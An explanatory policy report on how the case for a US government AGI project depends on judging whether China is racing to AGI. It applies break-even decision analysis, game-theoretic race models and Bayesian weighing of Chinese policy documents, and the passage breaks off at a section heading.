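# How sensitive the case for a US AGI megaproject is to misjudging China

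## What a US AGI project would be and why China is the reason given for it

Since 2024 a former OpenAI researcher and an advisory commission of the US Congress have proposed that the American government lead or fund a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before China does. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most or all cognitive tasks. The proposed project is modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and has a similar motive, the fear that a hostile power might get there first. As of December 2026 the government has not started such a project. The case for starting one depends partly on facts about China that the government cannot observe directly, and it may have to decide before anyone can establish those facts.

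### The terms

Definitions of AGI differ. The philosophical critique *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines it as a system that equals the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and can pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires only human-level ability in most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Many people who take the proposals seriously expect ASI to follow soon after AGI, because AI systems that can do AI research could help build better successors, which could do the research better still. Rendall and colleagues think this feedback loop may already be starting, given how much AI engineering coding agents now do.

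A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the phrase in 2014 to mean "complete world domination". AGI is supposed to produce such a lead in three steps. It would automate most labour, including research. The country that controls it would then pull ahead of others economically and technologically, and that lead would turn into military superiority. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that competition without such a prize is not a race. Countries compete over economic output, for example, but there is no finishing line, and a country that falls behind can catch up.

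A country is racing to AGI if the main goal of its AI effort is to reach AGI before others. A state can spend heavily on AI to make its factories more productive, and a company based there can announce that it wants to build AGI, without the country racing. Racing leads a country to prioritize slowing its competitors and avoiding rules that would slow its own developers.

A country can do both of those things without a national project. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title but relied largely on private companies and lighter regulation. From here on, "national project" means an effort that the government leads or funds with the declared aim of building AGI or ASI before rivals.

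### The two proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027, with superintelligence soon after, and expected the US government to step in around 2027 or 2028, once officials understood what the companies were building. The "Project" he imagined would resemble defence contracting and would not necessarily be a nationalised laboratory. The leading AI companies, the large cloud providers and the government would join in one effort that worked in practice as an arm of the national security state. This was partly forecast and partly advocacy, and the two are hard to separate in the text. He did not believe that a start-up could protect superintelligence from Chinese espionage or should command it, and he argued that a comfortable lead over China would leave time for safety work.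 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see the essence of the racing view in a passage from the series that begins "Superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and goes on to warn that China is still in the contest.

Five months later, in November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The USCC is a bipartisan body that Congress created in 2000 to report each year on the security implications of trade with China. Its recommendations are not binding. This was the top recommendation of 32, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Under the proposal, Congress would give the executive branch multiyear contracting authority, with funding, for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give the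 AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the American system for defence orders, which obliges suppliers to fill the government's orders before anyone else's.

That provides a funding channel and priority access to chips and equipment, but not a design for an organisation. Tong's Reuters article, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, noted that the commission stressed partnerships between government and industry but offered no specific investment strategy. The commission was also imprecise about the goal. It described AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains, and added in the same sentence that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, a newsletter article published on the day of the commission's report, pointed out that these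 are two different targets. The difference matters because a programme that stops at human-level systems carries different risks from one that continues to superintelligence, and might need a different amount of time and money.

The commissioners were clearer about the reason for the project. One of them, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI," but Obsolete found nothing in the commission's long report to support the claim.

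### What has happened since

Commissioners were still discussing the proposal in public three months later, when Axios (2025) interviewed the vice chair, Randall Schriver, and a fellow commissioner, Michael Kuiken. But the USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) contains 28 recommendations, and the published ones on technology do not repeat the proposal. Those on AI are mostly about denial and control, including location tracking for advanced chips and a shift from selling the best exportable chips to renting access to them through the cloud. The commission instead set a national goal for quantum computing, asking Congress to adopt "Quantum First" by 2030, with significant funding and a new quantum software institute. It also put a recommendation on "advanced technology competition" with China, which it ranked among its ten most important, in a classified annex, so the public record does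 not show whether that recommendation concerns AGI.

To justify the quantum goal, the commission wrote that it "presumes" China is racing to build code-breaking quantum computers and is probably hiding its most advanced work. This presumption is hard to disprove, because finding a secret programme would confirm it and finding none could be attributed to concealment. The commission's 2024 call for an AGI project had the same problem, but there the commission took a race for granted without saying that it was presuming one.

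The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, devotes a chapter to China's bid to control the "AI stack", from silicon wafers to model weights. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language news summary, the commission makes 30 recommendations. Those on AI would require independent security assessments and time-limited permits before Chinese open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) could be used in critical infrastructure and other sensitive settings. They would also make exporters of advanced AI chips certify that sales to China do not crowd out American demand for manufacturing capacity. Radio Free Asia mentions no AGI project. The commission's March research paper, *Two Loops* (2026), may help explain why. It treats AI as a long contest over industrial use, with cheap open models and China's factories strengthening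 each other. A country that fears losing that contest has reason to worry about robots and supply chains, and less reason to stake everything on one breakthrough. A change of leadership does not explain the omission, since Schriver now chairs the commission and Kuiken is vice chair.

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025, comparing it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. Its purpose is to speed up science. The Department of Energy is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data, and researchers are to use that platform to train models for particular sciences and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. The department aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. The order does not name AGI as an aim, so the mission falls outside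 the definition of a national project. But such a project could later use the mission's federally controlled computing power, organised data, and working agreements with the leading AI companies, which the department began to sign in December 2025.

Private companies already do much of what Aschenbrenner and the commission wanted the state to do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company knows how to build AGI, and both he and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have argued that democracies should have it before authoritarian states do. Money has not been an obvious obstacle. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to put $500 billion into data centres over four years, many times the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project. The US would therefore have an AGI effort even without a government project. A government project would add state security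 against espionage, first claim on scarce chips and power, and a single chain of command.

A US AGI project would also change who decides when to stop. In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to do so, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By the end of the month, leading AI executives had signed a safety accord with Trump, who had earlier dismissed the warnings as a hoax. The companies took these steps voluntarily and could reverse them. But a company can slow down because its own researchers are worried. The directors of a programme whose declared purpose is to beat China would find a slowdown much harder to justify while they believed China was close behind.

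### The assumptions behind the case

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out what someone has to believe for racing to make sense as a matter of national self-interest. They find four assumptions:

1. Developers can build AGI, or something about as powerful, soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. National security and prosperity depend crucially on who holds that advantage, the usual fear being that an authoritarian state would use it to dominate the world for good.
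4. Some other actor is already racing to AGI, or is likely to.

The case for racing relies on these assumptions in combination. If AGI is decades away, there is no hurry. If it gives only a large but temporary lead, a rival getting it first is a serious problem but nothing worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the second and fourth assumptions. They also argue that the dangers of racing are a severe problem for the case even if all four hold, but they reject racing because of those dangers combined with their doubts about the two assumptions. They concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race.

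The question here is only how much of the case for a US project holds if the fourth assumption, the one about China, is false. That assumption deserves separate treatment because it is the only one of the four about a particular government's plans. The others are about technology and power, and their truth does not depend on China. The China assumption is also the reason for urgency. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if China and others are not planning to build AGI quickly, there is no urgent need to race.

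Some arguments for building AGI quickly don't depend on a rival. AGI that worked as intended might cure diseases and raise incomes, and people who expect this would like it sooner whatever China does. Some researchers add that safety research on advanced AI requires having advanced AI to study, so slowing down would improve safety less than it seems to. These are reasons to build AGI early, but they give the government little reason to take over work that private companies are already doing, with military priority ratings and wartime secrecy. The proposals' case for a government takeover therefore depends on there being a rival.

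### Two ways of being wrong about China

Washington can misjudge China in two ways. It can build a national AGI project because it wrongly believes China is racing, which is a false alarm, or it can decide not to build one when China is racing, which is a missed race. An official could rule out a missed race by always building, or a false alarm by never building, but anyone who cares about both errors needs to estimate how likely each is and how much damage it would do.

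"China is racing" also tends to combine a claim about intent with one about capability. The first is that China's leadership wants to reach AGI before anyone else, enough to organise the country's AI effort around it. The second is that China could get there first if it tried. Speeches, plans and budgets are evidence about intent, while chips, electricity, talent and the quality of Chinese models are evidence about capability. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, separated the two in testimony to a House committee in April. On capability, he described a Chinese effort that reaches from chips and computing infrastructure to models and applications. On intent, he said that the goal of Chinese policymakers is not AGI.

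If Chan is right, rapid progress by Chinese laboratories does not by itself show that the state is racing to build AGI. A strong model from a Chinese company is equally consistent with a drive for AGI and with an industrial policy that aims to put good, cheap AI in every factory. The United States could as easily make the opposite mistake and fail to notice a race, though it might lose little if China's leadership were set on reaching AGI first but lacked the chips to do it. A capable country that is not racing now could also start at short notice, because it would already have most of what it needs.

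## Setting out the choice and finding the break-even probability

A two-by-two table is enough to compare a false alarm with a missed race. The US government either builds a national project or does not, and China either is racing to AGI or is not.

| | China is racing | China is not racing |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | F (false alarm) |
| Do not build | M (missed race) | 0 |

Each entry is how much worse off the United States would be with that option than with the better option in the same column. F is the extra loss from building the project when China is not racing, and M is the extra loss from not building it when China is racing. The better option in each column has a zero, but it could turn out badly. The United States could build in response to a real race and still end up in a war or lose control of its own system. To the extent that building causes those dangers, they reduce M.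 The units are arbitrary because only the ratio of F to M affects the choice.

Let p be the probability that China is racing. The expected loss from building is then (1 − p) × F, and the expected loss from not building is p × M. Building is better when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

The fraction on the right is the break-even probability, p*. If M is nine times F, p* is 10%, so even a small chance of a race justifies the project. If the two losses are equal, p* is 50%. If F is four times M, p* is 80%, and the government would have to be fairly confident that there is a race with China before building anything.

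Medicine uses the same rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the classic version, in which a doctor should treat a patient if the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. The formula is identical to the one for the project, with B in place of M and H in place of F. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of a low and a high threshold. Malaria can kill quickly, so a doctor may treat it even when it is not very probable, but would want near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. Supporters of a national project tend to focus on the danger of a Chinese AGI, which implies a low threshold for acting, while critics tend to focus on the harm the project itself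 could do, which implies a high one.

The formula works only if the probability and the losses are independent. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that a careless analyst can count one risk twice in conditions such as recurrent blood clots, where the new clot is both the diagnosis and the harm that the treatment should prevent. An analyst could easily make the same mistake with China by taking "racing" to mean "on course to get AGI first" and then also lowering M because China might fail, which counts China's chance of failure twice.

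### What a wrong estimate costs

Evidence about China can be stronger or weaker, but the US must either build the project or not. An error in estimating p therefore changes the decision only if the estimate and the true value lie on opposite sides of p*.

China either is racing or is not, so it may seem odd to speak of a true probability. The organisers of the forecasting workshop reported in *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* met a similar difficulty, and asked participants to imagine a perfectly rational forecaster with all the information that anyone could gather. The true p can mean the answer such a forecaster would give. (Officials can sometimes gather more information before they choose, and that has a value of its own, but the table assumes that they decide on what they have.)

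The expected advantage of building is p × M − (1 − p) × F, which equals (p − p*) × (F + M). If officials end up on the wrong side of the line, they give up that amount, so the expected cost of their mistake is:

|p − p*| × (F + M)

Suppose F is 30 and M is 70, so that p* is 30%. The true p is 15%, but officials estimate it at 50% and build. The expected loss is 0.85 × 30 = 25.5 from building and 0.15 × 70 = 10.5 from not building, so the mistake raises the expected loss by 15.

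An estimate of 31% or 95% would have led to the same decision and the same loss of 15, while an estimate of 29% would have led to no loss. If the true p is instead 35%, officials who estimate 95% are 60 points out but lose nothing, while officials who estimate 25% are only ten points out and lose 5. The largest losses come from choosing wrongly when the evidence, properly read, clearly favoured the other choice.

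Errors about F and M can do the same damage as errors about p, because they change p*. If the true p is 15% but M is 200 rather than 70, p* drops to 13%, so the officials who built made the right choice even though they were wrong about China.

### When beliefs about China do not matter

Everything so far assumes that F and M are both positive. If M is zero or negative, a project does not help even against a China that is racing, and with a positive F there is no probability at which the government should build. M could be zero or negative if two racing governments are much more dangerous than one, or if the project would slow the United States down. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) treats the effect of merging all Western AGI efforts on American speed as an open question, since pooling computing power would help but other effects of centralising might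 outweigh it.

People who are certain about China can still disagree about M. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise at the research organisation RAND. Participants, who had to advise the president, learned from simulated intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some advantage in return for an understanding with Beijing. The participants knew p and were arguing about M, though a role-play can't show how large M is.

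If F is zero or negative, the project is worth building even when China is not racing. Someone who thinks that a single government programme would be safer than several competing companies might hold this view, and would not need China as a reason. Medicine can usually ignore the possibility. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* restricts the formula to cases where the net harm is above zero, on the ground that every treatment does some harm. Nobody can assume that about a national project, because the alternative to it may be a private race with harms of its own. (If F and M are both negative, the rule flips, and the government should build only if China is probably not racing.)

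Two game-theoretic models show where the boundaries might lie. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development. The country that gets AGI first receives a larger payoff, and accelerating improves a country's chance of being first, which gives it an expected gain g. If either country accelerates, both bear a shared cost c, which represents catastrophes such as loss of control. In this report's terms, M equals g and F equals c − g, so the break-even probability is 1 − g/c. If g is larger than c, F is negative and each country should accelerate whatever the other does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. The break-even probability is 50% if c is twice g, and 90% if c is ten times g.

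M can never be negative in this model, because c applies in full as soon as China accelerates, and an American acceleration adds nothing to it. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for that possibility. In their model, each state either races to superintelligence or pauses. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of researchers. They express the harm from losing control relative to the benefit of winning safely, which they set at 1. If that harm is above a "cooperation threshold", a state prefers to pause if its rival pauses, so F is positive. If it is above a higher "unilateral break threshold", the state prefers to pause even if its rival races, so M is negative.

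For two evenly matched countries, a winner-takes-all prize and little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas put these thresholds at about 1.6 and 8.9. Whatever its rival does, a state should race if the harm from losing control is below 1.6 and pause if it is above 8.9. The rival's choice matters only between the two thresholds, where the break-even probability rises steeply, from 21% at a harm of 2 to 52% at 3 and 80% at 5. Two officials with the same intelligence on China could easily have estimates of that harm as far apart as 2 and 5.

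The model has a slant. Its pause stops all work on superintelligence, which goes much further than declining to build a government project. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, and Dung is another of the seven. But the algebra does not depend on who did it, and a reader who thinks a 15% risk is too high can use a lower figure. A lower figure does not simply favour racing, because a racer in the model gains speed by accepting risk, so a smaller risk also means a smaller gain in speed. With a 5% risk, the two thresholds move to about 2.9 and 5.2, so the range of costs in which the rival's conduct matters shrinks from both ends.

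### A 10% risk against a 20% risk

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue against a race to artificial superintelligence (ASI), but they include an example in which a self-interested state would build it. The United States is about to develop ASI and believes there is a 10% chance it would lose control of the system, with human survival at stake. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance China will develop ASI. That would end either in loss of control or in a decisive military advantage for China, and a state that puts its own survival first regards the two as equally bad. Such a state would therefore accept the 10% risk to avoid the 20% one.

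Let L be the loss in either disaster. The expected loss from building is 0.1L whatever China does. Not building leads to a loss of L if China goes ahead and no loss otherwise. So F is 0.1L, M is 0.9L, and the break-even probability is 10%. Since the estimate is 20%, the conclusion would change only if officials were overestimating the probability that China goes ahead by more than a factor of two. If the true probability were 5%, building would raise the chance of disaster from 5% to 10%.

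The example makes several assumptions:

- Losing control of ASI is no worse than Chinese dominance.
- If the United States builds, it is certain to get there before China, and the attempt does not start a war. Elsewhere in the paper Katzke and Futerman argue that a war is a serious danger.
- If the government holds back, no American company builds ASI either. If private firms would run the same 10% risk anyway, F falls to zero.
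- The 20% is the chance that China succeeds, so it already combines China's intent with its capability.
- AGI brings no benefits and the project costs no money.

The break-even probability depends most on the assumption that the two disasters are equally bad. If China would run the same 10% risk of losing control as the United States, and losing control is twice as bad as Chinese dominance, the break-even probability is 18%. If losing control is ten times as bad, which is not an extreme view of human extinction, it is 53%. The 20% estimate no longer justifies the project once losing control is more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance.

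A fuller account would also include the economic benefits of AGI and the investment. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the payoff from deploying AGI first as (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I. Here π is the chance that the system does what its developers intend, V is the economic value of AGI, S is the rival's market share, D is the damage if the system is misaligned, and I is the investment. Katzke and Futerman's example keeps only the term with D. Adding V makes F smaller, since AGI would be worth something even without a rival, while adding I makes F larger and M smaller.

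Later in the same paper, Katzke and Futerman give a payoff table for what they call a trust dilemma (a stag hunt), in which each side would rather hold back if the other does. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, F is 8 and M is 1, so the break-even probability is 89%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's critique of racing has four payoff tables. The first shows the view of those who favour racing, and each later table adds one more of the critics' objections.

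| Illustration | F | M | When building or racing is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman: on the brink of ASI | 0.1 | 0.9 | p above 10% |
| Katzke and Futerman: trust dilemma | 8 | 1 | p above 89% |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum: the case for racing | −1 | 2 | Always |
| The same, with the dangers of a mutual race added | −1 | 1 | Always |
| The same, with doubts about a decisive advantage added | 0 | 1 | Any p above zero |
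| The same, with the benefits of cooperation and deterrence added | 2 | 1 | p above 67% |

The two papers use different units, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to rely on their numbers for little more than the ranking of outcomes, so 67% and 89% are not estimates. But the advice in the tables changes from always racing to racing only if China is probably racing, and no new fact about China causes that change.

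### More than two states and two options

A single column for "China is racing" puts together situations that call for different responses. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts at a discussion of AGI risk thought US strategy could not ignore China, but cautioned against treating the competition as a simple or symmetric race. Splitting China's state by intent and capability gives four cases:

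| | China could get there first | China could not get there first |
|---|---|---|
| China intends to race | Not building may cost a great deal | Not building costs little |
| China does not intend to race | No race now, but one could start quickly | No rival to beat |

M in the original table is an average over the top row. Suppose not building would cause a loss of 100 against a racing China that could win, and would make no difference against one that could not. If there is a 70% chance that a racing China could win, M is 70, and with F at 30 the break-even probability is 30%, as in the earlier example. If the chance is only 20%, for instance because China lacks chips, M is 20 and the break-even probability doubles to 60%, even if beliefs about what Beijing wants stay the same.

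The government could also leave AGI to private firms, as it largely does now. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare this "Light-Touch" approach with a US national project. They rate the risk of losing control as high under both, and they rate the project as better on misuse but worse on war and the risk of locking in a bad political order. If they are right, F consists mainly of the added risk of war and tyranny, because most of the risk of losing control exists either way. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects advanced AI to end in disaster by default, and they would prefer an internationally agreed halt to either approach.

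A more active government could secure the firms by helping them protect their models from theft, and perhaps by taking some oversight powers, without running the work. The organisers of the forecasting workshop describe a case in which the White House gets a daily report on a company's training run and can stop the run on safety or security grounds. They do not count this as a government-led project unless the government also acquires the finished model.

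The government could go further and prepare a project without starting it, by drafting the contracts and legal powers and reserving sites and electricity. Work could then begin quickly if the evidence about China changed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a similar approach in spirit. Its strategy would concentrate on making the country resilient and keeping its long-term options open, rather than trying to win the race or restrict progress.

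Building openly can take several forms. One is the joint effort of companies and government that Aschenbrenner describes in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects Congress to provide trillions of dollars for its chips and power. The workshop's six professional forecasters and five policy experts put the chance of a government-led project at 34%, assuming that an American developer builds a system that speeds up AI research tenfold by 2035. They thought the most likely form was a consortium of laboratories (14%), followed by a single private contractor (9%), a government laboratory or a nationalised company (4% each), and legal compulsion (3%). The form affects F, because a contractor that answers to a civilian department is easier to shut down after a false alarm than a merged industry under military command, and it concentrates less power. Fear of concentrated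 power is the main reason Forethought tentatively opposes a single Western project.

Katzke and Futerman doubt that the US could avoid a Chinese response by building in secret. A project on this scale would be visible in its electricity use, construction, supply chains and the movements of its researchers, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. A project that tried and failed to stay secret might have the disadvantages of both secrecy and discovery.

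Adding a third option can create a second break-even point. Suppose again that F = 30 and M = 70, and that preparing a project leads to a loss of 5 if China is not racing and 25 if it is. Leaving AGI to the firms is then best when p is below 10%, preparing is best between 10% and 50%, and building is best above 50%. With only the original two options, officials who put p at 45% when it is really 15% would build, and their expected loss would be 15 higher than if they had left AGI to the firms. With the third option they would prepare, which is also the best choice at 15%, so their mistake would add no expected loss. This result depends on the invented losses for preparing. If those losses are larger, or if China cannot tell preparing from building, the range in which preparing is best shrinks or disappears.

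All of these tables are built on the assumption that China's conduct is fixed, so p is the same whether or not the United States builds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject that assumption. They argue that a country that holds back makes its opponents substantially less likely to race, while a country that races may persuade them that they have to race too.

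## Judging whether China intends to race to AGI

The break-even rule requires a value for p, the probability that China is racing. Estimating p means judging what China's leaders want, since M already covers their chance of succeeding. Analysts infer this from plans, budgets, scientific papers and speeches, and some draw opposite conclusions from the same sentence.

Bayes' rule turns such evidence into a probability. An analyst starts with the odds that China is racing and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence:

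odds after = odds before × P(evidence if racing) / P(evidence if not racing)

Evidence with a ratio above 1 makes a race more probable, and evidence with a ratio below 1 makes it less probable. Heavy spending on AI is weak evidence of a race, because China would almost certainly spend heavily if it were racing, but probably also would if it only wanted better factories. If the chances are 95% and 80%, the ratio is about 1.2, which raises a 50% probability of a race only to 54%. The ratios below are rough judgements meant to show the reasoning, and readers can replace any they disagree with.

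### General AI in the national plans

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI plan in July 2017, which is available in English as DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says China announced its intent to build AGI in this plan. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, quotes a supporting line from the plan in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025). The line lists mathematical models and theory for general AI among the research topics.

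The plan's main goal was broader: China was to become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an industry worth 1 trillion yuan. Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete, found that figure only slightly more optimistic than ordinary market forecasts. The plan's translators disagreed about its significance. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* includes one view that the plan was "not a moonshot" and another that it was a bureaucratic manoeuvre by those who wrote it. A government that wanted to lead in AI as a whole would probably have listed general AI among its topics whether or not it meant to race, so the ratio is about 1.1.

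The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, a system like ChatGPT that does many different tasks. Chinese state media have used it both ways. Heide notes in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that the state-run Economic Daily defined it as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", which sounds close to AGI. But ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, cites a People's Daily commentary that merely contrasted general-purpose AI with specialised AI.

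The Politburo, the party's 24 most senior officials, took up the term "general AI" in April 2023. According to Heide's translation of the official summary, they told officials to attach importance to developing it and to preventing its risks. ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier, and many governments would have wanted a policy on such systems by then, so a ratio of 1.3 seems about right.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy to 2030, followed in March 2026. It mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan, the economist Martin Chorzempa notes in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments. General AI appears in only part of one sentence. After encouraging work on AI agents, robots and other technologies, the planners promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", as translated in the LessWrong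 post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, by the consultancy Trivium China, calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Trivium thinks "explore" suggests that Beijing is not convinced that current methods are the only route to more general AI, and may not want to tie national strategy to a contested concept.

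A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that even a brief mention matters, because the promotion of provincial leaders usually depends on the priorities in the five-year plan. If so, the strength of the wording matters too. Trivium notes that the planners call for "extraordinary measures" to reduce dependence on foreign technology, and for "decisive breakthroughs" in chips, machine tools, basic software and several other fields. General AI is not on that list, although better chips would help anyone trying to build it. According to Johanna Costigan in the DigiChina collection, AGI is also absent from the government's 2026 work report, which sets out the year's tasks. Leaders who were racing might still have written these documents, but they would probably have emphasized their main goal more. A ratio of 0.6 seems reasonable for the plan's sentence, and another 0.6 for AGI's absence from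 the work report.

### Companies, ministries and cities

Several Chinese founders say they want AGI. ChinaTalk quotes Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek saying "Our destination is AGI" and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot calling it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI a certainty and ASI the ultimate goal. Robin Li of Baidu is more doubtful and says nobody knows yet how to reach it. American founders have similar ambitions, yet the US has no national AGI project, so what companies want is a poor guide to what their government intends.

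They would be a better guide if Beijing directed the companies' research. Charles Sun, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, argues that the state influences companies through subsidies and government purchasing but does not order them to build particular models. The Ministry of Finance, for example, has proposed a 20% discount for domestic products when officials compare bids. The incentives Sun describes favour Chinese chips, Chinese cloud services and open models, but none of them rewards progress towards AGI as such.

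Chinese ministries have funded what they call AGI, but on a small scale. When the industry ministry made it a funding area, the target was data centres with 1,024 graphics processors, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The ministry grouped AGI with humanoid robots and the metaverse. A Bank of China programme worth 1 trillion yuan over five years sounds more like a race, but it also covers robotics, new materials and biomanufacturing.

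City and provincial governments have been more enthusiastic. Within weeks of the 2023 Politburo meeting, Beijing's city government published measures to pool computing power and data for developers of large models, and to study other routes to general AI. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and Shanghai started its own programme in 2025. Each of these on its own might justify a ratio of 1.3.

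CSET examined Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 and found that most dealt with routine applications, but that a significant body of work concerned technologies that could lead to AGI. It concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI are genuine. They probably are, but a country with so many AI researchers would produce such papers even if its leaders had no plan to build AGI first. The findings are good evidence that some people in China are trying to build AGI, but they don't show that China is racing to do so.

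*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes a more unusual effort. An institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is working with Huawei to put AI into Wuhan's factories and services. A second group, led by Peking University, has built a "social simulator" that models a population's behaviour to help officials govern it. Researchers behind these projects think AI could become AGI by learning from real surroundings, or close simulations of them, as well as from stored text. A Chinese race to AGI might therefore look different from an American one. But Beijing would want more productive factories and closer social control even if it were not racing to AGI. Hannas and colleagues also treat DeepSeek's success as confirmation of a race, although a good model from a private company is mainly evidence of capability. Together, the papers, the Wuhan projects and the founders'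 ambitions might justify a ratio of 1.2.

Jamestown makes the most ambitious attempt to connect this activity with the leadership. It argues that Beijing treats frontier research and the spread of AI through the economy as two parts of one strategy, and that local trials of AGI policy have grown into a national goal. In April 2025 Xi Jinping, China's president, told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. That sounds competitive but concerns AI in general. Jamestown several times reads AGI into texts that do not mention it. It says, for example, that a 2018 speech by Xi "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used".

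If both deploying AI and doing frontier research count as evidence of a race, hardly any AI policy could count as evidence against one. Even if Jamestown is right that Beijing wants AGI and takes it seriously, AGI might be one of several goals, in which case China would not be racing in the sense that determines p.

### Spreading AI through the economy

In August 2025 the State Council (2025) issued its opinions on "AI+", a policy of building AI into science, industry, consumption and public services, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. Leaders racing to AGI would probably want AI in factories too, but they would be less likely than other leaders to organise their AI policy around such uses. A fair starting point is a likelihood ratio of 0.5, which means that this policy is half as likely if China's leaders intend to race as it is if they don't.

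Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole focus more on efficient models, adoption, and AI in the physical world. The spending figures are consistent with this. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, adds that Beijing wants other countries to use its cheap, open-weight models. American Affairs, a policy journal, warns against mistaking this for a lack of ambition, arguing that Beijing clearly wants to lead in AI but measures success differently.

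These priorities may partly reflect China's limited resources. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes them to a mix of industry constraints and government policy. If China wanted to race but lacked chips, it would also concentrate on efficiency, so the spending gap is weaker evidence of intent than it seems.

In early 2025, ChinaTalk staged a debate on this question between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". The Believer argued that China would build huge clusters if American export controls did not deny it the chips. The Skeptic replied that China had added an estimated million or more AI chips in 2024, in theory enough for several clusters of 100,000, but had scattered them across small and often underused centres. This is better evidence of intent than total spending, because it shows what China did with the chips it had. The Skeptic also pointed out that Baidu had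 to wait months for a licence to release its ERNIE chatbot to the public, which would be surprising if the government were racing to AGI.

ChinaTalk judged the Skeptic's case stronger, especially about the government. It also criticised the question for treating China as a single actor, when some founders dream of AGI and policymakers want practical results.

### Leaders' statements and the commission's evidence

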